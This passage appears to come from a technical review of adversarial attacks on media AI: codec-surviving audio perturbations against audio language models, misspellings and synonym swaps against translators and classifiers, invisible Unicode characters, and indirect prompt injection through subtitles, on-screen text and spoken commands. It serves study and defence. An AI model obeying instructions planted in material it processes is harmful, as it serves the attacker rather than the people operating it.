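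WaveGuard, a method from 2021, uses the same fragility to detect attacks. It transcribes a recording before and after slightly degrading it, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ. The degradation should disrupt a perturbation that depends on exact sample values without changing the transcript of unaltered speech.

### Changes made among the sounds a codec keeps

In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) dispute that compression protects a model. A codec discards some components of a sound and keeps others, so a change to the components it keeps should survive. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner had already made louder perturbations that survived MP3 compression, so the 2026 paper's claim that no earlier attack had survived a codec is too strong. Because MP3 compression has no usable gradient, Carlini and Wagner ran the real compression when computing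 the transcript but assumed it changed nothing when computing the gradient. Single steps were often wrong, but the errors averaged out.

Roh and colleagues use the same pretence for Opus and add a second idea. They start with EnCodec, a neural codec, which is a network trained to compress sound. Its encoder E turns a recording into a list of internal numbers and its decoder D turns them back into sound. The attacker changes the internal numbers instead of the audio samples:

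x′ = D(E(x) + δ)  with  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The limit doesn't apply to individual audio samples, as was also the case with the speech features that Liao and colleagues altered. While computing the attack, the researchers also compressed the altered audio with Opus at varying bitrates, so that the attack would not depend on a single bitrate. The attack produces an ordinary sound file.

The attack targeted three openly available audio language models, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. In the first setting, the model acted as a bank's telephone agent, and the attack tried to make it confirm a transfer or give out a PIN. In the second, the model screened recorded job interviews in English or Mandarin, and the attack tried to make it strongly recommend weak candidates. In the third, the model judged pieces of music, and the attack tried to make it call them human-made or report no copyright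 match. An attempt succeeded only if the model's output contained the target phrase word for word. The table gives success rates after compression at 128 kbit/s for the three models, in the order above.

| Setting | Attempts per model | Opus | MP3 | AAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank agent, speech | 50 | 88 / 82 / 48% | 88 / 82 / 38% | 2 / 66 / 0% |
| Interview, English speech | 25 | 88 / 84 / 36% | 92 / 84 / 36% | 8 / 76 / 0% |
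| Interview, Mandarin speech | 24 | 29.2 / 20.8 / 25% | 29.2 / 20.8 / 20.8% | 20.8 / 20.8 / 8.3% |
| AI-made or human, music | 40 | 100 / 92.5 / 97.5% | 95 / 85 / 95% | 85 / 65 / 65% |
| Copyright verdict, music | 45 | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 97.8% | 88.9 / 84.4 / 77.8% |

The attack's computation never included MP3 or AAC, so the MP3 results in particular show that the attack isn't tied to one codec. Opus and MP3 compression at 128 kbit/s barely reduced success, and the low success rates for Mandarin were just as low without compression. Opus at 16 kbit/s reduced success far more, to 10%, 36% and 2% for the three models in the bank setting.

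The study's headline result is an average success rate of 85.5% on Opus at moderate bitrates, compared with at most 26% for an attack on the audio samples. The 26% comes from Qwen2-Audio in the bank setting alone, so the fair comparison is with the new attack's 80% to 88% in that setting, which is still much higher. The 85.5% appears to leave out the Mandarin recordings. If every model and setting in the table counts equally, the Opus results average 85% without Mandarin and 73% with it.

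### Low frequencies explain most of it

The attack survives compression because about 88% of its energy is below 4,000 Hz, and codecs use most of their data for those low frequencies. The figure for the attack on the audio samples is 70%. EnCodec's decoder causes this concentration at low frequencies. Even random changes to its internal numbers produced sound almost entirely below 4,000 Hz.

Within any one frequency band, however, Opus preserved the two kinds of perturbation equally well. This weakens the stronger argument that the change survives a codec because it was made in a codec's internal representation. A useful control would be to attack the audio samples directly, using only low frequencies. If that worked as well, EnCodec would be convenient but not essential. The low-frequency explanation also fits the segment used to mute Whisper, which spreads its energy evenly across frequencies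 and was nearly cancelled by a simple low-pass filter.

AAC weakens the attack more on speech than on music because it cuts the most detail between 1,000 and 2,500 Hz, where EnCodec's decoder puts much of its output. Music with strong bass can also conceal the perturbation at lower frequencies. On music clips, 1.4 times as much of the perturbation's energy lay below 400 Hz as on speech, and AAC preserved that energy. Qwen2.5-Omni remained vulnerable to the speech attack after AAC, while the other two models were hardly vulnerable, so the codec explains only part of the result.

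### Audibility, access and the copyright task

People can usually hear energy at the frequencies that a codec preserves. In the bank setting, the change had about a quarter of the speech's power, compared with a thousandth in Olivier and colleagues' attacks on speech recognisers. An automatic measure of intelligibility stayed at about 0.90 out of 1, but a measure of sound quality fell to about 1.7 on a scale that runs to roughly 4.6. For the copyright clips, the difference between the altered and the original music had on average as much power as the music. Roh and colleagues say that a casual listener would not find the clips obviously corrupted, but a difference that large calls for a listening test, and they did not run one.

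The attack is also white-box, meaning the researchers had full access to the target model. Computing the perturbation for each clip took about eight minutes on a powerful graphics card, and perturbations made for one model did not fool the other two. On this evidence, a newsroom is exposed mainly if it runs one of these public models unchanged.

The copyright result needs the most caution because the researchers did not test a fingerprinting service. They asked Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model, for a verdict and made it write a phrase meaning that there was no match. The model has no database of registered recordings to check. Content ID compares fingerprints, so a perturbation that changes Qwen2-Audio's output has no obvious effect on Content ID. The 100% success rate is relevant to a company that replaces fingerprinting with a language model's output, which would be a bad idea even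 without attackers. The two songs from 2019 remain the better evidence for attacks on real copyright matching.

### Neural codecs used as a filter

Neural codecs might also help defenders, who could run every recording through one before transcribing it. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested this defence in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. A neural codec normally rounds its internal numbers to the nearest entry in a fixed list, then rounds the remainder using a second list, and so on. Using fewer lists compresses the audio more, which may remove a perturbation but also damages the speech. Roh and colleagues skipped this rounding when they made their attack.

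Prescott and colleagues used 1,000 audiobook recordings and small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They first computed untargeted perturbations against the recogniser without accounting for the codec. The table gives word error rates with perturbations limited to 0.1% of full volume.

| Codec before transcription | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3, 8 kbit/s | 19.6% | 17.5% |
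| Opus, 4.5 kbit/s | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec, 4.5 kbit/s | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC, 4.5 kbit/s | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi, 4.4 kbit/s | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs brought error rates nearly back to normal, which was 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0. MP3 and Opus raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate more than the attack did. Their bitrates were far below any a broadcaster would use on air, so these figures don't predict the effect of compression at 128 kbit/s.

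The neural codecs' advantage shrank once the attacker took the codec into account. The first attempt again computed the gradient as if the codec changed nothing, and it made the neural codecs look even safer. This suggested a flaw in the attack, because an attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Prescott and colleagues then replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient. Word error rates rose substantially at small and medium numbers of lists, and the apparent best setting largely disappeared.

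This also affects how to interpret Roh and colleagues' comparison. Their weaker attack, the one on audio samples, relied on the same pretence to get through Opus, and it may have failed partly because it lacked a good gradient. Other attacks of its kind might therefore do better than the 26% it achieved. Roh and colleagues write that the attack survives both kinds of codec, but they did not re-encode their finished files with a neural one, so it is unknown whether EnCodec with its normal rounding would stop it.

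### Codecs in broadcasting

The direct evidence on broadcast codecs in these studies concerns monitoring, which records channels to find out what they played. López-Ayala and colleagues' archive holds single-channel sound at 8,000 samples a second, compressed with AAC at 40 kbit/s or slightly more. They describe this as typical of large-scale monitoring and below consumer broadcast quality. Sound sampled at that rate contains nothing above 4,000 Hz. This limit would remove much of an attack that relies on high frequencies, but only about an eighth of the energy in Roh and colleagues' attack. The compression is also milder than the bitrate suggests, because 40 kbit/s at this sampling rate allows 5 bits per sample, whereas 64 kbit/s at EnCodec's 24,000 samples a second allows 2.7. Nobody has run Roh and colleagues' attack through such an archive, but there is little reason to rely on the archive's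 compression to stop it.

Television and radio also use codecs that none of these studies tested, such as Dolby Digital and the older MPEG Layer II. These codecs also keep the sounds listeners are likely to hear, so the general argument should apply to them. The success rates probably won't carry over, because Qwen2-Audio's rate in the bank setting fell from 88% with MP3 to 2% with AAC at the same bitrate.

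For material from the public, the codecs applied before it reaches the broadcaster matter more than the broadcaster's own. A voice message may arrive in Opus and a phone video in AAC, and the newsroom may convert either again before a model receives it. Roh and colleagues tested one compression at a time. A second or third compression could weaken the perturbation further, particularly if one of the codecs is AAC and the recording is speech.

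## Translation and text classification: altered characters and words

Text cannot be changed in small continuous steps, so an attack on text depends on how its edits affect the meaning. If replacing a word changes the meaning for a human reader too, the model may be right to give a different answer. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that changes are harder to keep imperceptible in text than in images. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) suggests four requirements that an altered text may have to meet, depending on the attacker's purpose: it should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, closely resemble the original and not look suspicious.

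An attacker who has the model's weights can use a gradient to choose replacements. If e is the list of numbers that represents a token, e′ is the list for a possible replacement and L is the loss that the attacker wants to lower, then

change in L ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

One gradient gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is reliable only for small steps, and swapping one token for another is a large step, so the attacker runs the model on the most promising candidates and keeps whichever works best. An attacker without the weights can instead query the model with different replacements and watch how the output changes.

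*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) surveys attacks that misspell words by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing letters. Other attacks replace whole words with near-synonyms. In one example from Morris and colleagues, changing "film" to "films" reversed a classifier's label for a film review. Attackers can also alter the characters stored in a file without changing the text on screen.

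### Misspelt text and the BLEU score

Most studies of translation report damage in points of BLEU, the score used above for Whisper's translations. It measures what share of the machine's words also occur in the human reference translation, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of matching single words, p₂ is the share of matching word pairs, and so on. B is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, when B lowers the score.

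Suppose the reference is "the police say the river has not burst its banks" and the machine translation has "now" instead of "not". The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, which gives a BLEU of 66. That is far higher than any score in this section, even though the translation falsely reports a flood. Researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test collection, and a fall of several points shows that the wording matches the references less closely, but not how many sentences have become false.

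Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, used BLEU to measure what spelling mistakes do to translation. They took transcripts of TED talks and collected real errors from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. They then replaced every word for which they had a recorded error. Google Translate's BLEU scores for translation into English fell by more than half:

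| Original language | Correct text | Text with errors | After a spell-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The errors affected about 40% of the French and German words and half of the Czech ones, far more than in most viewers' messages. But nobody had chosen them to mislead the translator, so an attacker who picked the most harmful errors might need fewer. Artificial errors did even more damage to research systems. Swapping two neighbouring letters in every word of at least four letters reduced the German score of Nematus, a popular translation toolkit, from 34.2 to 3.4. Belinkov and Bisk asked a German speaker to translate a heavily scrambled sentence, and the speaker had no trouble with it.

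Training on artificial errors helps somewhat. According to *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), this training recovered 20% of the lost BLEU for Czech and 50% for German, and changed the score on correct text by less than one point. It made no significant difference on MTNT, a separate collection of noisy online text.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because translation models have changed so much. They also apply better to comments and messages than to subtitles generated by speech recognition, which usually produces wrong words rather than misspelt ones.

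### Copying a commercial translator

Outsiders can't compute gradients on a commercial translator, so for *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) trained copies. They sent about 4.5 million English news sentences to Google, Bing and Systran, collected the German translations, and trained a model on each set. The copies scored within 0.6 BLEU points of the originals. The researchers estimate that the data for such a copy could cost as little as $10.

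They then attacked the copies with the gradient method described above and tried the resulting text on the real services. One goal was to replace a chosen word in the German translation with its opposite. The table shows the results for 200 news sentences. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Service | Success on the copy | Share of those that also worked on the service | Share of all attempts |
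|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | about 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | about 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | about 18% |

An attacker can prepare many sentences and use the ones that work, so a success rate of 10% to 19% is enough to be useful. In a separate example, the researchers changed "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help, and Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C, which is mild. The attacks on opposites changed 10% to 13% of the tokens in each sentence. Wallace and colleagues counted these changes but did not measure whether people thought the English kept its meaning, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable translations of a changed sentence.

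Researchers have also found universal phrases that disrupt the translation of almost any text they are added to. Adding one German word seven times made Systran's translations nearly unrelated to its translations of the original text, with a BLEU score of 5.5 between them. Adding seven random tokens left that score at about 60. Another phrase made Bing omit both the phrase and the text after it in 76 of 100 tests. These phrases look like gibberish, so anyone who reads the source text would notice them. But an editor who reads only Bing's translation would see fluent text and might not notice that part of the original is missing.

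Copying the model made attacks more successful but wasn't essential. Attacks made on an ordinary model trained on public data worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half the rate for attacks made on the copy. This limits the defence that Wallace and colleagues propose, in which the service returns slightly different translations that mislead anyone training a copy. In a simulation, the defence reduced the share of attacks that transferred from 38% to 27%, but it made translations somewhat worse. Two models trained on separate halves of the same data shared 11.5% of their weaknesses, which protection against copying would not remove.

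This is direct evidence that the attacks worked on commercial products in April 2020. The researchers reported the problems to all three companies, whose services have changed since.

### Speech translation for subtitles and dubbing

Some newer systems translate speech into text in another language without first writing a transcript. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, attacked such systems by replacing verbs, nouns and adjectives with other forms of the same word, as in "you bring us happy" instead of "happiness", and keeping the changes that did the most damage. Because searching with audio would take too long, they chose the changes by testing written transcripts on a text translation model. A synthetic voice then read the altered sentences aloud.

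They report that HuBERT-CMOT, the best of their research models on unaltered speech, lost an average of 7.4 BLEU points. The table shows its scores.

| Translation | Human recordings | Synthetic voice, original words | Synthetic voice, altered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 21.8 | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| English to Catalan | 28.2 | 33.5 | 18.4 |
| English to Arabic | 16.2 | 19.5 | 14.5 |
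| French to English | 30.9 | 30.9 | 22.0 |

The drop from the first column to the last averages 6.9 points, not 7.4. The two figures would match if the 14.5 for Arabic were a misprint for 12.5, which is also closer to the 12.7 and 12.8 of two similar models.

More importantly, the 7.4 figure compares human speakers with a synthetic voice, which the model translates better from English. When both cases use the same voice, the altered words lower the score by about 10 points, so the 7.4 figure understates the effect of the grammar changes.

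Any listener would hear these mistakes, unlike the inaudible perturbations that mislead speech recognisers, and an attacker would have to speak the altered sentence or replace the soundtrack. The attack is more useful as a severe test of how a system handles non-native speakers, whom broadcasters interview every day. Real speakers don't pick the most harmful mistakes, as the search did, so the system should do better on an average interview.

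Issam and colleagues' defence trains the model on altered text instead of altered speech, which is expensive to produce. This defence raised scores under attack by an average of 3.4 points over an ordinary model. Training on altered synthetic speech added another 1.4 points but lowered the score on human recordings by 3.6 points. A much larger pretrained translation model was more accurate before the attacks but still lost an average of 5.2 points under them.

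The tests used volunteers reading single sentences, whereas subtitles also have to fit the time and space available. A dubbing system would speak a wrong translation aloud, but the study measured only the text. Because the study used research models and data, it does not show how much the attacks would degrade the translations of a professional subtitling system.

### Word substitutions in news stories

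A text classifier sorts articles by topic or flags abusive comments. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues tested four published word-substitution attacks on a topic classifier for AG News, a public collection of news stories. The classifier, a version of the 2018 language model BERT, sorted 94.6% of unaltered stories correctly. The most successful attack, TextFooler, fooled it in 85% of attempts.

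Hauser and colleagues doubted that the altered stories still meant the same. For each attack, they showed people 100 substitutions in context and asked whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 5 meant "somewhat agree". Most attacks replace several words, so the researchers estimated how often every substitution in a successful attack would reach that score:

P(valid) ≈ Σ over i of [ P(attack changes i words) × qⁱ ]

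where q is the share of individual substitutions that people accepted.

| Attack | Success rate on AG News | Substitutions above 5 | Estimated share of successful attacks that keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 13% | slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 3% | about 1% |

If each of TextFooler's word substitutions has a 24% chance of keeping the meaning, an attack that changes two words has a 5.8% chance, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. This assumes that good and bad substitutions occur independently. Hauser and colleagues argue that this assumption makes their estimate too high, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But the estimate could also be too low, since some texts are easier to reword than others. If a quarter of the texts had only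 good substitutions and the rest only bad ones, about a quarter of the attacks would keep the meaning, not 4%.

Morris and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without that assumption, by asking people about whole passages. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", people gave TextFooler an average of 3.28 for preserving the meaning and another attack, GeneticAttack, 2.70. In one film review, an attack changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which alters the meaning so much that a classifier would hardly be wrong to stop calling the review positive.

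The researchers then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate across five text collections fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The limit on how similar two swapped words had to be caused most of the drop. When the researchers removed only that limit, the attack succeeded in 53–87% of attempts, whereas removing the grammar check made almost no difference. Hauser and colleagues saw the same effect when they gave PWWS TextFooler's original, looser word-similarity limit, which reduced its success on AG News from 65% to 16%.

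Other evaluations are more favourable to the attacks. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that people judged altered film reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people judged a text's sentiment the same before and after a synonym swap in 71% of vulnerable examples and 85% of ordinary ones.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Hauser and Morris tested whether the meaning had stayed the same. The other two studies tested whether readers would still give the text the same label, which is an easier test to pass. A long, enthusiastic review is still enthusiastic after a few odd substitutions, and a football report is still about sport if an attack changes "narrow win" to "thin triumph", or even to "narrow defeat". The label is the fairer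 test for a topic classifier, so the estimate of 1% to 4% probably understates the harm these attacks can do to news sorting. The exact meaning matters much more in translations and summaries.

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that people could write a substantial number of meaning-preserving attacks by hand, and that the best algorithms produced equally natural text. A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), found that people's substitutions were closer in meaning than those of most algorithms. Published success rates of 80% or 90% are therefore a poor guide to the risk, but a press officer or spammer who writes their own text can keep revising it until it reads well and the classifier mislabels it.

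To defend a classifier, Hauser and colleagues train it on stories with randomly substituted words. In use, the classifier also scores eight randomly reworded copies of each story and adds up the results. On AG News, this cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered stories by less than one point. However, they describe the rewording step as reversing attacks that had already succeeded, which suggests that the attacker searched for word changes that would fool the classifier without that step. An attack designed with the step in mind might do better.

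### Changes that do not show on screen

If a reader sees the same text, there is no argument about whether its meaning has changed. A computer stores each character as a number, and Unicode, the standard list of these numbers, has separate entries for letters from different alphabets even when they look alike. The Latin "i" in "bridge" is number 105, while a Cyrillic letter with the same shape is number 1110. Unicode also contains a zero-width space, number 8203, which takes up no room on screen.

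A tokenizer is the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose one has a small vocabulary that includes "bridge", "br", "id", "dge" and "ge", but neither of the unusual characters. At each point it takes the longest piece it knows:

| Text on screen | Stored numbers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| bridge | 98, 114, 105, 100, 103, 101 | bridge |
| bridge, with the Cyrillic letter | 98, 114, 1110, 100, 103, 101 | br + unknown + dge |
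| bridge, with a zero-width space | 98, 114, 105, 100, 8203, 103, 101 | br + id + unknown + ge |

The model has learned the meaning of "bridge" from the single token in the first row, which it never receives in the other two rows. Many newer language models have no unknown token because their tokenizers can fall back on the bytes a computer uses to store each character. An altered word can still break into unfamiliar pieces in these models.

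*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of change, as well as characters that delete their neighbours and control characters that reverse the order in which text appears. The reversing characters exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. In one example, the screen showed a request to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits were 4321, and the French translation used 4321.

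The attack needs only the model's outputs. It starts with random changes, combines the ones that do the most damage, and repeats the process. The researchers allowed up to five changes per text and attacked five open models and three commercial services. All eight were vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change.

The commercial translators were Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure service. Replacing one letter of "paypal" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same made Google translate the name into Russian as the word for "father". In the main test, translations got worse as the number of changes increased, and examples made for one service also worked on the other. Because queries cost money, this test used only 20 sentences per service and a shorter search than for the open models. The results are good evidence that both products had the weakness, but 20 sentences are too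 few for a precise success rate.

To test comment moderation, the researchers ran 50 abusive sentences through Perspective, a commercial Google service that scores how abusive a text is, and 250 through an open classifier from IBM. Look-alike letters, reordering and deletions reduced the IBM model's performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on the IBM model, perhaps because its tokenizer discards them. In one example from the paper, hidden deletions lowered an insult's abuse score from 96.8% to 8.2%.

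People who want to get round a comment filter often don't bother to hide the change. An abusive commenter only needs the victim to understand the insult, and doesn't have to preserve an original text or avoid suspicion. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) describes a database of altered spellings that people have written online, and contrasts them with machine-made ones such as "dem0cr@ts". *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that visually similar characters caused large drops in the performance of language models, while people were affected only mildly or not at all.

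Invisible changes matter more when an editor will read the text before publication. They can also make a document hard to find. Boucher and colleagues got about 990 million results when they searched Google for "The meaning of life", but none when they added 250 invisible characters to the phrase. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used unusual encodings to control the results of specific Google and Bing searches. An archive that indexes the stored characters without cleaning them could fail to return a press release altered in these ways. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes this kind of attack on software that checks claims against written evidence. The attack often altered the names and main verbs that link the evidence to the claim.

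In the flooded bridge example, the uploader can't insert a Cyrillic letter into the transcript by speaking, because the speech recogniser generates the text. The risk comes from material received as text, such as comments, web pages, press releases and subtitle files from outside suppliers. Deletions are the hardest to deliver, since most programs don't include deleted characters in copied text.

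### Cleaning the text, and later language models

Invisible changes are easier to defend against than faint perturbations in pictures or sound, because software can detect exactly which characters are present. Boucher and colleagues suggest removing invisible characters, resolving deletions and reordering, and replacing look-alike letters with common ones before the text reaches the model. They also tested a single defence for all four cases, which renders the text as an image and converts it back with character recognition software. It stopped every attack based on invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those based on look-alikes, but recognition errors lowered BLEU on ordinary text by 6.2%.

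An international broadcaster can't delete every unusual character, because Persian spelling uses one of the invisible characters and the Cyrillic letters in these attacks are ordinary letters in Russian or Ukrainian. A rule that flags words mixing two alphabets would be safer, though it would also flag some brand names and jokes.

Security teams knew of such tricks before 2021. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a study of attacks that use zero-width characters against commercial text services, describes a 2018 phishing campaign that used them to get malicious links past Microsoft's filters. The services that Boucher and colleagues tested may well have added cleaning steps since those tests.

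Research on large language models has applied the same characters to different tasks. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) examines how well GPT models understand computer code that contains all four kinds of hidden change. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) tests seven open models, with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, on harmful requests that their safety training should make them refuse. Neither task shows whether a current model would mistranslate an altered press release or put it under the wrong topic. A model trained on a lot of misspelt and mixed-alphabet text might recover the word from its context, but this needs to be tested on ordinary news text.

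The evidence for media tasks is uneven. In these studies, Perspective is the closest example to a working comment filter, and AG News is the closest to news sorting. None of the studies tested attacks on a broadcaster's subtitling software or a system that decides which advertisements appear beside an article. An advertising system that relies on a topic classifier could have the same weaknesses found with AG News, but how often they would lead to a wrong placement also depends on the publisher's other rules and on whether anyone checks the page.

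## Instructions hidden in the material a language model reads

A press release can mislead a language model by including a sentence addressed to the model, such as an instruction to leave a product recall out of any summary. The sentence needs no misspellings or invisible characters. If a newsroom's model follows it, the writer of the press release has carried out an indirect prompt injection, which is indirect because the newsroom, not the attacker, is using the model. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the fault as a mismatch of authority. The writer of a web page may decide what appears on it, but has no right to redefine the task of somebody who reads it with a model.

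Unlike an adversarial example, a prompt injection doesn't have to stay within a size limit, so the attacker's text can be in large letters. A model that follows the text has usually read every word correctly. It fails because the newsroom's instructions and the submitted material reach it as one sequence of tokens, with nothing that reliably separates them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares this with SQL injection, in which a website treats text typed into a form as a command to its database.

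Better perception does not protect a model from these attacks and may make it more vulnerable. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added misleading speech to videos and tested eight models. On their hardest collection, the speech affected PandaGPT the least. They attributed this to its poor grasp of speech rather than to robustness.

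Prompt injection and adversarial perturbation can overlap. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes writing faint text into an image while limiting the change to each colour value, as in an ordinary adversarial example. With a limit of 8/255, the best version had success rates of 41.2% and 37.6% on two measures, compared with 23.6% and 6.0% for the best perturbation transferred from another model. Faint words apparently transfer to an unfamiliar model better than faint noise does, probably because all such models have learned to recognise text.

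### Bing Chat and the first demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) coined the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. They tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. Injected instructions could make a model summarise search results wrongly, show only some of its sources, or run further searches for evidence to support the attacker's claim.

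These demonstrations included no success rates, and the product has changed since. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24% to 47% of cases on InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for this kind of attack.

Greshake and colleagues also noted that search chatbots made factual mistakes, mixed up trusted and untrusted sources and cited one another's errors without any attacker's involvement. An inaccurate news summary is therefore not evidence of an injection. To show that an injection took place, somebody has to find the instruction in the source material and, ideally, check that the output changes when they remove it.

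### How one clip reaches the summary model

Bureau Veritas' *Attacking AI Video Processing*, a post by a security consultancy, includes a simple template for a system that summarises video. Separate programs analyse the clip, and the software pastes their results into one prompt, scene by scene, under a request for a concise summary. The post warns that the template is not meant for real use, but it shows clearly how many ways there are into the prompt. For the flooded-bridge clip, they would be these:

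| Part of the prompt | Where it comes from | How the uploader can put words there |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The upload form | By typing them |
| Transcript | Speech recogniser | By saying them, or adding a voice to the soundtrack |
| Subtitles | A text stream inside the video file | By writing them into the stream |
| On-screen text | Character recognition on selected frames | By filming a sign or laying text over the picture |
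| Caption | A model that describes frames | Only indirectly, through what the picture shows |
| Object labels | A classifier with a fixed list | Hardly at all, beyond causing a wrong label |

Unlike the earlier attacks that forced a chosen transcript, saying the instruction aloud requires neither the recogniser's weights nor a hidden perturbation. The recogniser passes the instruction on by transcribing it accurately, and if the speaker used Portuguese, the translation model translates it into English. For the attack to work, only the language model that reads the resulting text has to obey the instruction.

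*Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey, found that transcribing speech and then summarising the text was still the most widely used approach, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also describes such chains as widely adopted. Newer audio language models skip the transcript, which removes one route for an attack but also the written record in which an editor might have spotted the hidden instruction.

Instructions hidden in subtitles may be the hardest for an editor to notice. Subtitles are a separate stream in the file, so someone who plays the clip with them off never sees them, while the software may copy them into the prompt in full. Bureau Veritas notes that most text subtitle formats have no length limit, which would let an attacker add far more text than the rest of the material contains. On-screen text is less dependable for an attacker, because the software reads only some frames and may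 miss an instruction that appears briefly.

The template labels each part, but an uploader can imitate the labels because they are also text. A subtitle could contain text that looks like the end of the material and the start of a new request from the newsroom. Imitated formatting was among the more successful strategies against both GPT and Claude models in a large public contest on prompt injection, described below.

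Another model may then read the summary model's output. In the safety-benchmark taxonomy, cross-agent injection occurs when one compromised system plants instructions in messages that other systems read. A summary is less likely than a transcript to pass on an instruction, because the model rewrites its material and would have to copy the instruction into its own text. An archive stores the transcript word for word, so an assistant that retrieves it a year later receives the instruction intact, even if the first model ignored it.

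Bureau Veritas also asks whether developers check every part of the prompt or assume that a filter on one part will catch what another lets through, but the post has no measurements. Its follow-up, *Attacking AI Video Processing Tools*, releases software for making test videos whose speech and on-screen text disagree, but also reports no results. The available success rates come from tests on research models and a few commercial ones.

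### Commands inserted into video and sound

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, inserted an explicit command into images, videos and recordings. In videos, it appeared as black text on white for three seconds, at the beginning, middle or end. In recordings, a synthetic voice read it out. The harmless command was to print a random string instead of answering the user's question, so the researchers could tell exactly when the model had obeyed.

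Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, carried out the command in 28.2% of videos and 25.1% of images. Kimi-Audio-7B did so in 12.6% of recordings. Even when models did not carry out the command, it often interfered with their answers. The share of video questions answered correctly fell from 37.6% to 25.4%.

The study shows that an attacker can change a model's task with a spoken or filmed sentence, without computing anything. A newsroom can't assume that its own model would obey injected instructions a quarter of the time, because the models tested are small and date from before 2026, and a three-second card of text is among the crudest injections.

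### False statements that the model believes

Chen and Ghadiyaram tested newer models, but mostly with statements rather than commands. On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, they chose a wrong option at random and had a synthetic voice announce it as the answer. In other runs they put the text on screen. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's option. The first column is above zero because models sometimes pick that option by mistake anyway.

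| Model | No attack | Speech | On-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.7% | 60.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 43.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 32.2% | 41.0% |

The effect comes from the words rather than the extra noise. Unrelated speech left the results for two of the models almost unchanged. When another language model wrote a persuasive phrase for each question, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the wrong option 61.4% of the time.

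The attacker here had the advantage over an uploader of knowing the question and the possible answers, and of having the voice repeat the answer throughout the clip at double volume. On another collection, MMA-Bench, the voice only named a wrong object, and Gemini 3.7 Flash followed it in 0.8% of questions about the picture and 6.7% of questions about the sound. But an uploader can easily guess that a newsroom will ask for a summary, and may not need to know much more.

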